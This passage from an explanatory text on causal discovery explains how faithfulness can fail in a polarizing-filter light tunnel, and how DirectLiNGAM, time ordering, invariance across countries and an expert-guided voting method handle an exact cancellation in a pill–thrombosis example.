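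Physical devices avoid the doubt about the database. Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann (2025) built two computer-controlled chambers, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, in which a program sets some variables and sensors record others. They know the causal graph from the physics and how the chambers were built, and they checked it with interventions. A random number generator can set the inputs, so the premise of independent noise holds for those inputs by design.

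The light tunnel also shows how ordinary physics can violate faithfulness. Light passes through two polarizing filters that the computer can rotate, and its brightness beyond them is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filters' angles. If the computer picks each angle independently and uniformly from a half-turn, the difference between them is equally likely to take any value, whatever θ₁ is. Brightness is therefore independent of θ₁ alone, and of θ₂ alone, so PC would delete both true edges, as it does with the two coins and the bell. Randomizing one filter's angle would not reveal its influence while the other kept turning at random, but it would if the other were held still.

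If the computer instead picks both angles from a quarter-turn, brightness does depend on each angle. It averages 50% of the maximum when θ₁ is at either end of its range and 82% when θ₁ is in the middle. The average is symmetric about the middle, so the correlation is still zero and Fisher's Z test would still fail to detect the dependence. For these pairs, faithfulness fails in the first design and holds in the second, although the filters and the physical law are the same. Whether faithfulness holds can therefore depend on how the causes vary as well as on the mechanism.

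### Other kinds of information

Some methods replace part of the conditions with other assumptions. DirectLiNGAM, for example, can recover the pill graph despite the exact cancellation. It looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals from regressing each other variable on it. Pill use meets this test, but thrombosis does not if the noise is non-normal, because the residual of pregnancy is a mixture of the same noise terms as thrombosis, uncorrelated with it but not independent of it. The method therefore puts pill use first, then pregnancy, then thrombosis, and an ordinary regression gives the direct effect of 0.4. This requires assuming linear relations, non-normal noise and no unmeasured common causes.

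Knowing the time order also makes the cancellation harmless. But the smoking example shows that regressing thrombosis on all earlier measured variables gives the wrong estimate of the effect when something unmeasured influences both pregnancy and thrombosis.

A third kind of information comes from comparing settings. Repeating a study in different populations can expose a cancellation, as Pearl also suggested to Freedman. Peters, Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed a related idea into a formal method in 2016. It looks for a set of variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting. Suppose the pill reduces pregnancy by 0.5 in one country and by 0.3 in another. The regressions for thrombosis are:

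| Predictors of thrombosis | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Pill use alone | 0 | 0.16 |
| Pregnancy alone | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Pill use and pregnancy | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.8 |

Only the last pair of coefficients stays the same, so the method identifies both variables as causes of thrombosis. It assumes that the countries do not differ in anything else that affects thrombosis. If diet differed and changed the risk of clots, even the true causes would fail the test. If the countries did not differ at all, every set of variables would pass, and the method could not identify the causes.

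Investigators can also ask someone who knows the subject. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, run eight search algorithms and decide by vote which edges exist. When the vote is close, or the algorithms give conflicting directions, the method consults an expert, either a person or a language model. In place of the Markov and faithfulness conditions, it assumes that each algorithm is right more than half the time about whether an edge exists, and that the expert does better than guessing. On clean data from benchmark networks, it beat a standard version of PC in 18 of 26 settings on a score that combines missing and false edges, but in only one setting on false edges alone. The experts were simulated, so the results do not show how often real experts do better than guessing.

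This approach would not help with the pill. The expert only judges edges that enough of the algorithms have found, and cannot propose new ones. Algorithms that rely on independences, or on scores that reward simple graphs, all omit the arrow from the pill to thrombosis, so a doctor acting as the expert would probably never get to judge whether the pill causes blood clots.
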